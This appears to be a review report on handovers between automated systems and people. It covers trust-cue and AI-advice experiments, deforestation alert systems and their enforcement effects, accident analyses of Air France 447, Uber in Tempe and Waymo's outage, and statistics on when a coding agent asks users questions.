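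The program issued a cue if a participant chose the drone during the storm and had also done so at at least one of the previous two checkpoints. Four groups each received a different kind of cue, and a fifth received none.

| Cue | Participants | Chose to inspect by hand, good → bad weather | d′ in bad weather | Accuracy in bad weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 15% → 22% | 0.38 | 60% |
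| Red warning sign | 18 | 11% → 37% | 0.52 | 62% |
| Falling tone | 22 | 20% → 42% | 0.61 | 65% |
| Written warning | 29 | 17% → 63% | 0.92 | 72% |
| Drone with cartoon eyes | 19 | 20% → 37% | 0.54 | 62% |

Without a cue, people hardly changed their behaviour in the storm, even though the thunder, the darkness and the indicator were all signs of trouble. They were right about 86% of the time when they inspected a picture themselves in the storm, so they would have done much better by relying less on the drone. The most effective cue was the written warning, "This choice might not be a good idea", which was the only one that referred to the choice the person was making. Its effect on d′ was fairly large (0.75 standard deviations), but the differences in accuracy between the groups were not statistically significant. The analysis left out another 78 people who did not get far enough through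 the experiment, mostly because they steered the drone off the route.

The result seems to conflict with McGuirl and Sarter's study and Kunze's, in which pilots and drivers, respectively, benefited from continuous displays. Okamura and Yamada suggest that their participants had too little time to learn what the indicator meant for the drone's performance. The storm period covered only nine checkpoints in the analysis.

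In a second drone experiment, with 70 people, Okamura and Yamada found that a simple cue also helped people who trusted the drone too little (*Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment*). In *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction*, Fukuchi and Yamada (2023) tested a way to show fewer cues. Participants divided 60 distorted-text puzzles between themselves and an AI system that solved half of them, and the cue was the AI's confidence. A model predicted whether each person would choose the AI with and without the cue, and the program left out cues that would make little difference. The 52 people who received cues selected this way chose about as well with few cues as with many. In a comparison group that received cues at random, people chose worse with fewer cues. The difference was statistically reliable but small.

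Three experiments support the same conclusion, though all came from closely connected researchers and used simple online tasks. The method also depends on knowing when the person would do better than the machine. In the drone experiments, the researchers set the machine's reliability themselves. A real system would have to estimate it, and if it was overconfident, it could fail to give the cue.

### Confidence shown with each answer

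Many systems show a percentage beside every answer and leave the person to decide how to use it. Engineers often assume that calibrating the percentage makes it more useful. Nizri and colleagues tested this in two experiments. In one, 150 people saw the forecast chance of rain and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people acted as loan officers and saw the predicted chance that a borrower would repay. Each person went through 20 cases and learned the outcome after each.

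Calibration cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain predictions and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loan predictions. But people's decisions followed the calibrated predictions about as closely as the uncalibrated ones.

The researchers then corrected for the way people perceive probabilities. *Prospect theory*, a psychological account of choice by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, holds that people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. If the stated probability is $p$, the perceived one is

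$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

With $\gamma = 0.71$, a value estimated for people in the United States, a stated 90% feels like about 79%, and a stated 10% feels like about 17%. The correction inverts this function. If the calibrated probability is 79%, the screen shows a little over 90%, in the hope that the reader will perceive it as 79%.

In both experiments, people's decisions followed these corrected numbers significantly more closely than the calibrated ones. A control group saw numbers corrected in the same way but paired with random outcomes, and its decisions followed the numbers less closely. The effect therefore depended partly on the predictions proving right. Part of it may be statistical, because the correction spreads the numbers out, and a wider spread tends to raise a correlation. However, if the classifier is overconfident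 under haze or cloud, a correction that makes people follow it more closely will lead to worse decisions.

This suggests that a handover system should use the calibrated score for the trigger, because the threshold depends on it, and adjust only the number on the operator's screen. In a pilot test by Fukuchi and Yamada, the AI's raw confidence similarly guided people better than a fitted estimate of its chance of success, probably because the fitted values bunched near 0% and 100%. Nizri and colleagues also cite work in which people made more accurate decisions when an AI appeared more confident than it was. The evidence gives moderate support to the view that the best number to display isn't always the calibrated one, but much less to any particular correction.

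Questionnaires about trust are a poor substitute for observing what people do. In the rain and loan experiments, participants' decisions differed depending on which of the real predictions they saw, but they reported the same level of trust. In one experiment reviewed by Fike and colleagues, people reported less trust in an AI after seeing it make errors, but their reliance on it fell less than their trust ratings did.

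### Rejecting advice that is right

People often make too little use of a good aid even when it reports its certainty. McCarley (2020) gave participants an aid that had a d′ of 3, which on its own would be right about 93% of the time, and that reported its certainty on each case. Participants working with the aid performed close to the level of the least efficient strategies McCarley considered, and they made worse use of it than pairs of people make of each other.

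People's responses also depend on what the advice says. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, had 373 people judge whether written accounts of events such as car accidents were true. Each account came with a verdict, supposedly from an AI lie detector with an accuracy of either 54% or 89%. The verdict and the participant's answer both used a 100-point scale from certain lie to certain truth.

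Participants' answers were on average 19 points closer to "truth" than the AI's when its verdict was "lie", but only 5 points closer to "lie" when its verdict was "truth". The difference is a medium-sized effect (0.55 standard deviations). Participants also disagreed more with "lie" verdicts as the AI's stated confidence rose. The scale explains part of this increase, because a cautious answer near the middle is further from an extreme verdict than from a mild one. But disagreement did not grow with confidence when the verdict was "truth", so the scale can't be the whole explanation. The paper suggests that people assume honesty by default, are reluctant to accuse anyone, and overrate their own ability to spot lies.

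Participants reached an AUROC of 0.76 with the 89% accurate AI, compared with 0.90 for the AI alone. With the 54% accurate AI, they reached 0.57, not significantly better than the AI's 0.54. The researchers assigned confidence at random, so high-confidence verdicts were no more likely to be right than low-confidence ones, and ignoring the confidence did not make participants less accurate. They lost accuracy by overruling verdicts that were right 89% of the time. A bank analyst who reviews suspected fraud makes a similar kind of decision, though with training and more than a minute per case.

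### Training and experience

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) examined whether trained people respond better. It compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with 702 university-educated members of the public aged 25 or younger, from nine countries. Each person had seven or ten seconds to classify an aircraft as friendly or hostile. In most trials they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

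On the easier aircraft, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, and the public in 9.0%. The rates were 8% and 18% among trials in which the advice was wrong, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and knowledge of AI. Cadets changed their answers more often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5% of trials) than when testing was described as still under way (4.6%), while the public switched about equally often in both cases. Relying more on a better-tested adviser is sensible in principle, but it could not help the cadets here because the researchers had set the accuracy of the advice independently of the description.

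The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice equally often, in about 45% of trials. That figure is probably too high. The number of trials used to calculate it matches the number of all easy trials with AI advice, and the paper counts anyone who did not switch answers as having rejected the advice. A cadet who was right from the start and whose answer the AI confirmed would then count as having rejected correct advice.

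Military training is one possible reason for the cadets' advantage, but the comparison can't isolate its effect. Members of the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI tools were far more familiar. The cadets also all came from one institution and volunteered in return for course credit.

Taking over a task demands more than accepting or refusing advice. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 people watched a simulated robot explore four tunnels. Eleven were novices, eleven had some knowledge of robotics, and five were experienced. They could intervene once per tunnel by giving the robot a new point to head for. The researchers then continued the simulation to see how much ground the robot covered.

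Novices stepped in significantly earlier than the others, often before the robot had reached the place where it would get stuck. The more experienced participants gave it time to free itself. The robot covered significantly more ground after the experienced participants' interventions than it did alone, but not after the novices' interventions (p = 0.13), some of which left it worse off. Novices rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10 on average, close to the experts' 6.8, while the middle group averaged 4.2. In one tunnel, the robot did better alone than with human help, because it made no serious mistake until late in the run and only a few people noticed that mistake.

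This evidence is early, because the study had only five experts and one intervention per run. The analysis also treats all 108 runs as independent, although each person contributed four, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. The robot never signalled that it was in difficulty, so participants had to judge when to act. Most of them, especially novices, said they would prefer the robot to signal for help. A signal at the point of failure might have kept novices from stepping in too early, but it would not have shown them where to send the robot. Several novices directed it into a narrow tunnel where it could get stuck again.

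## How satellite alerts are used in the field

Deforestation alerts are the best-documented example of satellite classifiers passing cases to people on a large scale. Software searches new images of tropical forest for missing trees, and rangers, prosecutors and village patrols decide whether to go and look. Global Forest Watch, a free monitoring website, shows one family of these alerts to hundreds of thousands of people, according to its *Triumphs and Challenges of Using Deforestation Alerts in Peru* (2019).

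A deforestation system sends out an alert for every patch where it detects a loss, so people receive nothing about patches where it detects none. The confidence level ranks the alerts for the people who receive them, much as the risk score ranked cases in the Swedish mammography trial. They may visit a low-confidence patch later or not at all, whereas in flood mapping, low confidence is the reason a map goes to an analyst.

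### How an alert gains confidence

The website's oldest alerts are called GLAD, after the University of Maryland laboratory that produces them. *GLAD Deforestation Alerts, Explained* (Weisse and Pickens, 2020) describes how a program compares each new Landsat satellite image with older ones and flags any square of 30 by 30 metres where the canopy seems disturbed. An alert starts as "unconfirmed" and becomes "confirmed" if one of the next four images also shows a loss. The system deletes alerts that aren't confirmed within six months.

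An alert can be correct and still go unconfirmed. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, 65% of the alerts first raised in 2017 were never confirmed, which Weisse and Pickens attribute to persistent cloud as well as errors. Plants can also grow back over a small clearing before the next clear image.

Since January 2026, the website has combined four systems in one map layer. *Looking for the Quickest Signal of Deforestation or Vegetation Disturbance Globally* (Berger, Carter and colleagues, 2026) describes this layer. The table also draws on *Uptake of Deforestation Alerts with WRI tools* (Carter, 2025).

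| System | Images | Pixel size | Coverage | Time between images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLAD-L | Landsat, optical | 30 m | Tropics | 8 days |
| GLAD-S2 | Sentinel-2, optical | 10 m | Amazon basin | 5 days |
| RADD | Sentinel-1, radar | 10 m | Humid tropical forest | 6–12 days |
| DIST-ALERT | Landsat and Sentinel-2, optical | 30 m | World | 2–3 days |

An alert in this layer normally starts at low confidence after a first detection and rises to high confidence once further images from the same system support it. It reaches the highest level when a second system detects a loss in the same pixel within 180 days. Berger and colleagues write that this practically eliminates false alarms, because two systems with different data and methods rarely make the same mistake.

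Ensembles also treat agreement as evidence. Agreement between radar and optical alerts is stronger evidence than agreement in the satellite tests where all ensemble members shared one frozen encoder, because radar passes through the cloud and haze that confuse an optical system. Agreement between GLAD-L and DIST-ALERT is probably weaker evidence, since both use Landsat images.

The confidence levels count detections and don't correspond to any stated probability. They also differ between systems: GLAD confirms an alert after two detections, while DIST-ALERT requires at least four for high confidence, according to Global Forest Watch's *Near-Real-Time Disturbance Alerts for All Vegetation Globally are Now Available on GFW*. DIST-ALERT is the only system outside the tropics, so an alert in Canada can never reach the highest level, which requires more than one system, however obvious the loss.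 A ranger who wanted to apply Chow's rule would first have to check enough alerts on the ground at each level to find out how often they are right.

### The cost of waiting

Confirmation can take weeks or months, and cloud can delay even the first detection. Fires burned forest in and around Indonesia's Berbak National Park in September and October 2019, but most of the GLAD alerts appeared between March and May 2020, and some as late as August. Combining alert systems shortens these delays. In the Amazon basin in 2021, users of three combined systems learned of forest loss nine days earlier on average than users of any single system.

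Whether a patrol team should wait for alerts to be confirmed depends on how fast the clearing grows and how many patrols are available. Suppose 100 unconfirmed alerts arrive, 60 of them are real, and a team can make 60 visits. If it leaves at once and picks alerts at random, it reaches about 36 clearings. If it waits six weeks and confirmation perfectly separates real alerts from false ones, it reaches all 60, but each clearing is six weeks older. Waiting is then better only if a late visit to a clearing saves more than 60% as much forest as an early one. If the loggers finish within a month, a late visit may save nothing.

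Cloud cover leaves some true alerts unconfirmed. Weisse and Pickens advise most users to work with both confirmed and unconfirmed alerts, since acting only on confirmed ones may mean acting too late. This advice suits GLAD because its designers already set a high threshold for alerts. They accepted missing some disturbed pixels to limit false alarms, reasoning that a few flagged pixels in a large clearing are enough to prompt a visit.

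### From the screen to the forest

In Peru, office staff usually review alerts before anyone travels to the site. The protected areas service uses them to decide where to send its staff, and environmental prosecutors use them to find possible crimes and support evidence in existing cases. Charities often filter the alerts for villages and print them on maps. Global Forest Watch found that the most successful agencies had a fixed routine of selecting the important alerts, investigating on the ground, and reporting to the authorities or the public.

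Global Forest Watch's *Supplied with Tech, Indigenous Forest Monitors Curb Deforestation* (2021) describes the response to one alert in the Peruvian community of Vista Hermosa. A forest monitor saw pink pixels inside the community's boundary on a smartphone map. She and the other monitors walked there, found stumps, took photographs and returned to the village, where the community decided what to do.

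Many alerts never lead to action in the field. World Resources Institute's *Use of Near-Real-Time Deforestation Alerts*, a case study of Peru, concludes that governance is a bigger obstacle than the technology. Agencies lacked money and staff for field visits, or could not tell which of them was responsible. Some users said the officials who should have acted were corrupt.

Field tests in Uganda ran into basic problems. Mongabay, an environmental news outlet, reports that trainers taught more than 50 staff in four protected areas to use GLAD between November 2016 and May 2017. Some ranger posts had no working solar batteries to charge the devices, and few had a good enough internet connection to load the map. Rangers could not reach some sites, and some rangers struggled with satellite navigation or had little interest in going. Trained rangers often moved to other parks, so their replacements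 needed training.

The rangers investigated 214 alerts and found signs of tree loss at most of them, though often beside the flagged pixel rather than inside it. Floods or elephants had caused some of the damage. Two alerts led the rangers to illegal clearings they had not known about, where they prevented further cutting.

Park managers preferred to see every possible alert, including likely false ones, before deciding where to send patrols. This is consistent with the laboratory finding that people tolerate false alarms better when they can check them. Checking a recent image takes a manager minutes, while a ranger sent to a false alarm may lose a day.

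### How often an alert leads to a fine

Brazil has the best figures on what happens after an alert. Its DETER system sends daily alerts to Ibama, the federal environmental enforcement agency. Technicians at the national space research institute produce the alerts by interpreting satellite images with help from software, so DETER is better evidence of how officials respond to alerts than of how well a classifier works alone.

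Brazil also maps deforestation once a year, independently of the alerts, so researchers can measure how much the alerts miss. Ferreira da Silva Filho (2022), in *Essays in Public Economics*, overlaid the two kinds of map. DETER flagged about 10% of the newly deforested area in 2011 and more than 40% in 2020. The share of the flagged area that was actually deforested also rose, to 70% in 2019. Most of the rest had thinned but was still forest.

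He then divided the Brazilian Amazon into squares of 15 by 15 km and checked which ones received a deforestation fine in the same year as new clearing. His estimates for 2011 to 2020 come to roughly the following:

| Per 100 deforested squares in a year | With an alert | Without an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | 40 | 60 |
| Squares with a fine | 9 | 4 |
| Squares with a fine because of the alert | 3 | – |

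Of the deforested squares with an alert, 22% had a fine in the same year, and about 15% would have had one even without the alert. Inspectors also use helicopters, regular patrols and reports from citizens, so they can fine people in squares where the DETER satellite system missed the clearing. The chance that any one alert leads to a fine is probably below 22%, because a square covers 225 square kilometres and the fine may be for a different clearing.

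To estimate the effect of alerts, Ferreira da Silva Filho compared squares month by month. Before an alert, the chance of a fine followed the same trend in squares about to get an alert as in deforested squares that were not. It rose by one percentage point in the month of the alert and by two in each of the next two months, and the increase then faded over about nine months. Part of this rise could come from the clearing itself, since neighbours may also complain about a large new clearing. But fires in deforested squares without an alert did not raise the chance of a fine, which suggests that the alerts themselves mattered.

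A quick response also seems to make a fine more effective. Inspectors seized equipment in about 8% of cases overall, and 1.5 to 2 percentage points more often when they issued the fine in the same month as an alert. This difference disappeared when the alert was three months old. Inspectors who arrive late can still see the cleared land, but have more trouble finding the person who cleared it.

Officials can now sometimes act without visiting the site. Ibama (2024) reports 999 embargoes covering about 280,000 hectares in "Remote Control", an operation based on satellite monitoring. An embargo puts the land on a public list that restricts its owner's trade and bank credit. Imposing embargoes remotely avoids the distance and staffing problems that delay patrols, but it also removes the visit that would expose a false alarm, so the image evidence has to be better. In the year to July 2025, Ibama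 issued 3,976 violation notices and embargoed more than 5,000 square kilometres, according to MercoPress (2025).

MapBiomas' *Relatório Anual do Desmatamento no Brasil* (2026) reports that 42.0% of the area cleared across Brazil between 2019 and 2025 overlaps with a federal or state enforcement action. MapBiomas, a Brazilian mapping project, checks each alert against high-resolution images. Its figure is much higher than the earlier 22% but doesn't conflict with it, because MapBiomas counts embargoes and other actions as well as fines, includes state agencies, and measures area, which gives more weight to the large clearings that inspectors favour.

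The figure that newspapers are more likely to repeat is 65%, up from 5% in 2019. It includes land whose owners had a permit to clear it, as Mongabay's *Amazon deforestation declines as Brazil reduces forest loss nationwide* (2026) makes clear. It also compares a single year with a seven-year total, so officials have had longer to deal with the older clearings. The mix varies greatly between states:

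| State | Share of cleared area with an enforcement action | Share with a permit |
|---|---|---|
| Amazonas | 82.4% | 0.3% |
| Pará | 56.4% | 1.3% |
| Maranhão | 12.7% | 40.8% |
| Tocantins | 14.7% | 68.6% |
| Brazil | 42.0% | 29.2% |

An overlap doesn't show that an alert caused the action. If two-thirds of fines in places with alerts would have happened anyway, as Ferreira da Silva Filho estimates for the earlier decade, then the share of land where alerts caused the action is much smaller than 42%.

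### Whether alerts save forest

*Near Real-Time Forest Monitoring Can Decrease Deforestation*, by Moffette, Alix-Garcia and colleagues, is the widest study of the alerts' results, covering 22 tropical countries. The researchers took a random sample of forested squares of one square kilometre and tested whether deforestation changed once GLAD alerts were available, and whether it changed once somebody had subscribed to alerts for that place. Availability made no significant difference. In Africa, subscription lowered the probability of deforestation by 18% relative to its level before 2016. If 5% of squares had lost forest in a typical year, a reduction of that size would bring the figure down to 4.1%.

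A subscriber draws an area on the map and receives weekly emails with the coordinates of new alerts, as Hamilton (2021) explains in *Subscriptions to satellite alerts linked to decreased deforestation in Africa*. According to the University of Maryland, the researchers excluded subscriptions from academics, from staff of the World Resources Institute, which runs the website, and for areas over 100 million hectares. The remaining subscribers probably had some intention of protecting the forest.

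The main weakness of the result is that people choose where and when to subscribe. A park might subscribe in the same year that it hires more rangers, and a comparison before and after subscription would then attribute the rangers' effect to the emails. The finding that alerts did nothing where nobody subscribed fits the idea that someone has to act on them, but it fits equally well with subscribers having hired more rangers.

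The study also did not record whether subscribers opened the emails, visited the sites or reported anyone. In a presentation for the institute, Carter attributes the 18% to the "use" of alerts, which is a stronger claim than the data support.

Moffette and colleagues found no clear effect in Asia or South America. In *Alert System Shows Potential for Reducing Deforestation, Mitigating Climate Change*, Lundeberg quotes Moffette's explanation that GLAD added more in Africa because countries such as Indonesia and Peru already had monitoring systems. Colombia and Venezuela made up a large part of the sample, and political unrest there may also have affected the results. The first explanation is plausible, since an alert can only change what people do if it tells them something they didn't already know. But the researchers proposed it after seeing the results, and the data covered only the first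 two years of the alerts.

Brazilian studies use cloud cover to separate the effect of inspections from the choice of where to inspect. DETER can't detect clearing under cloud, so cloudier places get fewer inspections regardless of how well they are protected. Assunção, Gandour and Rocha, in *DETERring Deforestation in the Amazon*, used this to show that monitoring and enforcement together reduced deforestation and didn't simply move it to neighbouring areas. With a similar method, Ferreira da Silva Filho estimates that the alerts saved almost 450 square kilometres of forest a year, or about 6% of annual deforestation. The method assumes that clouds affect farmers only through inspections. Rain also makes it harder to burn cleared vegetation, but this would tend to make the estimated effect too small.

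A randomised trial avoids such assumptions. *Satellite-based deforestation alerts with training and incentives for patrolling facilitate community monitoring* (Slough, Kopas and Urpelainen, 2021) describes a trial with 76 indigenous communities in the Peruvian Amazon, 39 of which were chosen for the programme by public lottery. Each chosen community picked three monitors, who received training, a smartphone app, monthly alerts and pay for a monthly patrol. Three of the 39 never took part, two because nearby illegal activity made it unsafe for programme staff to reach them.

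| | Estimated change in forest loss per community | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First year | −8.4 hectares | −19.4 to +2.6 |
| Second year | −3.3 hectares | −13.6 to +7.0 |
| First year, communities at higher risk | −22.0 hectares | −46.3 to +2.3 |

Rainforest Foundation US, the charity that designed the programme, announced these results as drops of 52% and 21%. The results are much less certain than that, because all three intervals include no change. Pooling the data with five similar trials elsewhere gave a clear reduction, though a smaller one than in Peru. This is evidence for community monitoring in general, but weaker evidence for the alerts themselves, because the programme combined them with training and pay. Monitors paid to patrol without alerts might have done nearly as well.

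The trial does show that people can get better at responding to alerts. Monitors walked no further over the first year, but their reports of deforestation doubled, probably because they learned where to look. Their neighbours became less willing to contribute to patrols and relied less on gathering information as a group. Slough and colleagues see this as a sensible division of labour. But the community also depends more on three monitors, and might notice less deforestation if they stopped patrolling.

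### The effect of the confidence label

None of these studies isolates the effect of the label. Moffette and colleagues counted subscriptions, regardless of which level of alert subscribers acted on. The Peruvian trial compared a whole programme with no programme. In Brazil, people examined the images before an alert went out. To measure the label's effect, the website's operators could hide it from a random half of new subscribers and record which alerts each group visited, how soon, and what they found.

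The closest available comparison is between types of alert. Ibama also receives satellite alerts for fires, mining and selective logging, and Ferreira da Silva Filho found that none of these caused more deforestation fines. This is unsurprising for mining and selective logging, which are different offences from deforestation. The result for fires is more informative, because farmers in the Brazilian Amazon use fire to clear land and every forest fire there is illegal. Inspectors apparently respond to what an alert is about, and a fire alert may be correct without showing that anyone is clearing forest.

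Confidence levels indicate how likely it is that vegetation has disappeared, whatever the cause. In Uganda, for example, elephants could be responsible even when two satellites both show that the trees are gone. Global Forest Watch has started to add the probable cause to alerts in the tropics, which could help a ranger more than another level of confidence would.

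## Accidents and operating records of vehicles, aircraft and software agents

On 1 June 2009, the autopilot of Air France flight 447 disconnected over the Atlantic. The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The crew received an alert that did not state its cause, and had about a minute to work it out. The plane hit the sea less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and everyone on board died.

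### Air France 447

The BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, reconstructed the flight from recorders recovered from the seabed in 2011. Aircraft measure airspeed with pitot probes, which are small forward-facing tubes. Ice crystals probably blocked this aircraft's probes briefly, and its speed readings stopped agreeing. The disagreement between sensors triggered a handover, much as disagreement between networks in an ensemble can. Control passed to two copilots, because the captain had left the cockpit a few minutes earlier to rest.

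| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects. The copilot in the right seat takes control and pulls the nose up. A stall warning sounds briefly, twice. |
| 2:10:16 | The other copilot says that they have lost the speeds. |
| 2:10:36 | The left speed display is correct again. |
| 2:10:51 | The stall warning begins to sound continuously. The copilot flying adds thrust and keeps pulling up. |
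| about 2:11:42 | The captain returns. The warning stops after 54 seconds, with the aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. |
| 2:14:28 | The recording ends. |

A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift. Pilots recover by lowering the nose, but the crew never did so for long enough.

The computers detected the fault, the alert sounded and the copilot took control at once. The handover failed only at the last step, when the copilot had to fly the aircraft. In the control mode that remained, the aircraft would practically have held level flight by itself, and the BEA concludes that it needed only moderate inputs, mainly to keep the wings level. All the speed displays were correct again after about a minute, but by then the copilot's inputs had taken the aircraft outside its safe range of flight.

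One reason was that the computers had identified a conflict between the speed readings but displayed no message about it. The screen listed only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot, and new messages quickly replaced old ones while the second copilot tried to read them aloud. He realised that the speeds were wrong, but neither copilot called for the procedure that covers this fault. Both had practised it in a simulator, but never at high altitude, where the autopilot normally flies the aircraft.

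Neither copilot mentioned the stall warning. The two brief warnings at the start may have seemed false, and the BEA found that crews who lost airspeed readings in earlier incidents had also tended to dismiss stall warnings. This is some evidence for the cry-wolf effect outside the laboratory, although the BEA also blames a lack of stall training.

The warning then became misleading. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the readings of the wing's angle as invalid and the warning stopped, so it was silent during parts of the deepest stall. Lowering the nose, the correct response, made the readings valid and brought the warning back. On at least two occasions the copilot seems to have responded by pulling up again. Silence could mean either that the aircraft was safe or that the computers had no usable data, the same ambiguity as in the blank areas of the rescue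 robot's pictures.

### Uber in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and a single operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and intervene. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's data and published this sequence:

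| Seconds before impact | Label given to the pedestrian | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Will stay still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Will stay still |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Will stay still, or move along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Will stay still, then will move along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's path; the car plans to steer around it |
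| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; a one-second pause begins, with no alert |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | First alert; the car starts to slow gently |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | The operator takes the wheel |

The software used an object's past positions to help predict its path, but discarded them whenever the object's label changed. It therefore repeatedly lost track of a pedestrian crossing the road. It also treated unknown objects as stationary, so it applied the least caution when the classification was most uncertain.

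The software's label for the object began changing several seconds before the crash, a sign of uncertainty, but the system was not designed to alert the operator when this happened. An early alert might have been enough to prevent the crash. When the label changed for the second time, 4.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 80 metres away. If an alert had sounded then and the operator had braked hard after 2.7 seconds, the average takeover time in the pooled simulator and road studies, about 28 metres would have remained. The car needed about 21 metres to stop at the braking rate that police calculated for it. If the alert had sounded 2.6 seconds before impact, when the label changed to "bicycle", an operator with the same takeover time would not have braked before the car hit.

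However, the operator was watching a television show on a phone and might have needed longer than average. A trigger that sounded whenever an object's label changed for a second time would probably have gone off for many harmless objects.

Uber's software sometimes detected hazards that did not exist, and the company didn't want the car to brake violently for them. It had therefore added a one-second pause, during which the car neither braked hard nor alerted anyone, and relied on the operator to see real hazards. This made false alarms less harmful but made any error the operator missed more dangerous. When the pause began, the car was about 22 metres from the pedestrian, so immediate full braking would have removed most of its speed. The design did not allow hard braking merely to make a crash less severe, whereas the UN regulation on lane-keeping systems requires a car to brake by itself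 when a collision is imminent.

The human side of the handover was also weak. The operator looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up only about one second before impact. Less than five months earlier, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one (Fortune, 2019). A camera recorded the operators, but the NTSB found that Uber rarely checked the recordings.

Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have recognised the pedestrian and started braking more than four seconds before impact. Uber made this estimate itself, after learning what had gone wrong. If the estimate is right, better tracking would have made a handover unnecessary.

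### Waymo during a power cut

When a Waymo driverless taxi is uncertain, it has to request help from remote staff. The cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation that it is safe to go. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the outage caused a sharp rise in requests. A backlog formed, and some responses came late enough to add to the congestion.

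Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of several cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo then suspended the service, told the cars to pull over and brought them back to its depots in groups. Waymo's statement establishes that its staff fell behind on requests, but omits the number of requests and the length of the delays.

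The trigger worked here too, and staff were available, but they could not respond in time because the uncertain cases arrived together. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars, each with a 1% chance of asking for help in any given minute. If the cars ask independently of one another, staff receive about 10 requests a minute, and more than 20 in only about two minutes a day. A team that can answer 20 a minute would seem more than large enough. If a power cut then raises the chance to 10% for a third of the cars, requests rise to about 40 a minute and the queue grows by about 20 every minute. It stops growing only when so many cars are waiting that new requests fall to 20 a minute.

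Waiting is also more harmful for a taxi than for a flood map, because a waiting taxi may block a junction and create a confusing scene for the next taxi.

Hiring enough staff for the worst day would leave most of them idle on all other days. Waymo chose instead to reduce the number of requests. It said it had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when the service was small, and would now give every car information about regional outages so that the cars could cross dark junctions "more decisively". One judgement about the whole outage can then replace thousands of separate checks. But a wrong judgement would affect every car in the area, and fewer checks would be left to catch it.

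### When nobody responds

A handover needs a fallback in case the person does not respond. UN Regulation No. 157, which has 57 parties according to the United Nations treaty record, requires a *minimum-risk manoeuvre*. After at least ten seconds without a response, the car switches on its hazard lights and brakes to a standstill, normally at no more than 4 m/s². It must stop in the safest place it can reach, which may be the hard shoulder if the system can change lanes, or its own lane if it can't. The system then switches off, and the driver can't use it again until they restart the engine.

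At 130 km/h, a car covers 360 metres while it waits for the driver to respond, and braking to a stop adds about 160 metres. The United Nations regulation therefore treats events known in advance differently from unexpected ones. Before a motorway exit, for example, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before the exit even if the driver never responds. At 130 km/h, that means at least 520 metres ahead.

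When a problem is unexpected, the car must issue the request as soon as it detects the problem, which may be too late to leave the same margin. If the lane markings disappear 150 metres ahead, a car at 130 km/h gets there in about four seconds. It may slow down, but unless there has been a severe failure, it has to keep driving for up to six more seconds in the conditions that triggered the request. The fallback works only if the automation gets worse gradually. If a network misreads the road with high confidence, the car issues no request and the ten-second period does not begin.

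Stopping is also not always safe or possible. One stationary car with its hazard lights on is a manageable risk on most roads, but the risk is greater when many cars stop on the same day, as they did in the San Francisco outage. An aircraft can't stop in flight. The nearest equivalent for flight 447 would have been to hold a steady pitch and thrust until the speed readings returned, which is roughly what pilots are supposed to do by hand under the procedure for unreliable airspeed.

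In June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must show that these systems pose no unreasonable risk. The vehicle's own fallback matters much more when there is no driver on board to receive a takeover request.

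### Software agents that stop to ask

Software agents log every question they ask and every interruption, so their developers can study very large numbers of handovers. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. Each user instruction sets off about ten actions on average, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions. Users make about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. The agent therefore does much of the work without a person deciding on each step, and its questions are one of the main opportunities for someone to step in.

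Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares how often the agent asks with how often people interrupt. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones. As tasks became harder, its questions also increased faster than users' interruptions, and it asked more often than they interrupted. The commonest reasons were as follows:

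| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
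| To request passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only some of these stops reflect uncertainty about whether the agent is right. An agent that stops because it has no password, for example, can identify exactly what it needs. Among the stops made by humans, corrections are the closest to missed handovers, because the agent continued when asking a question might have helped.

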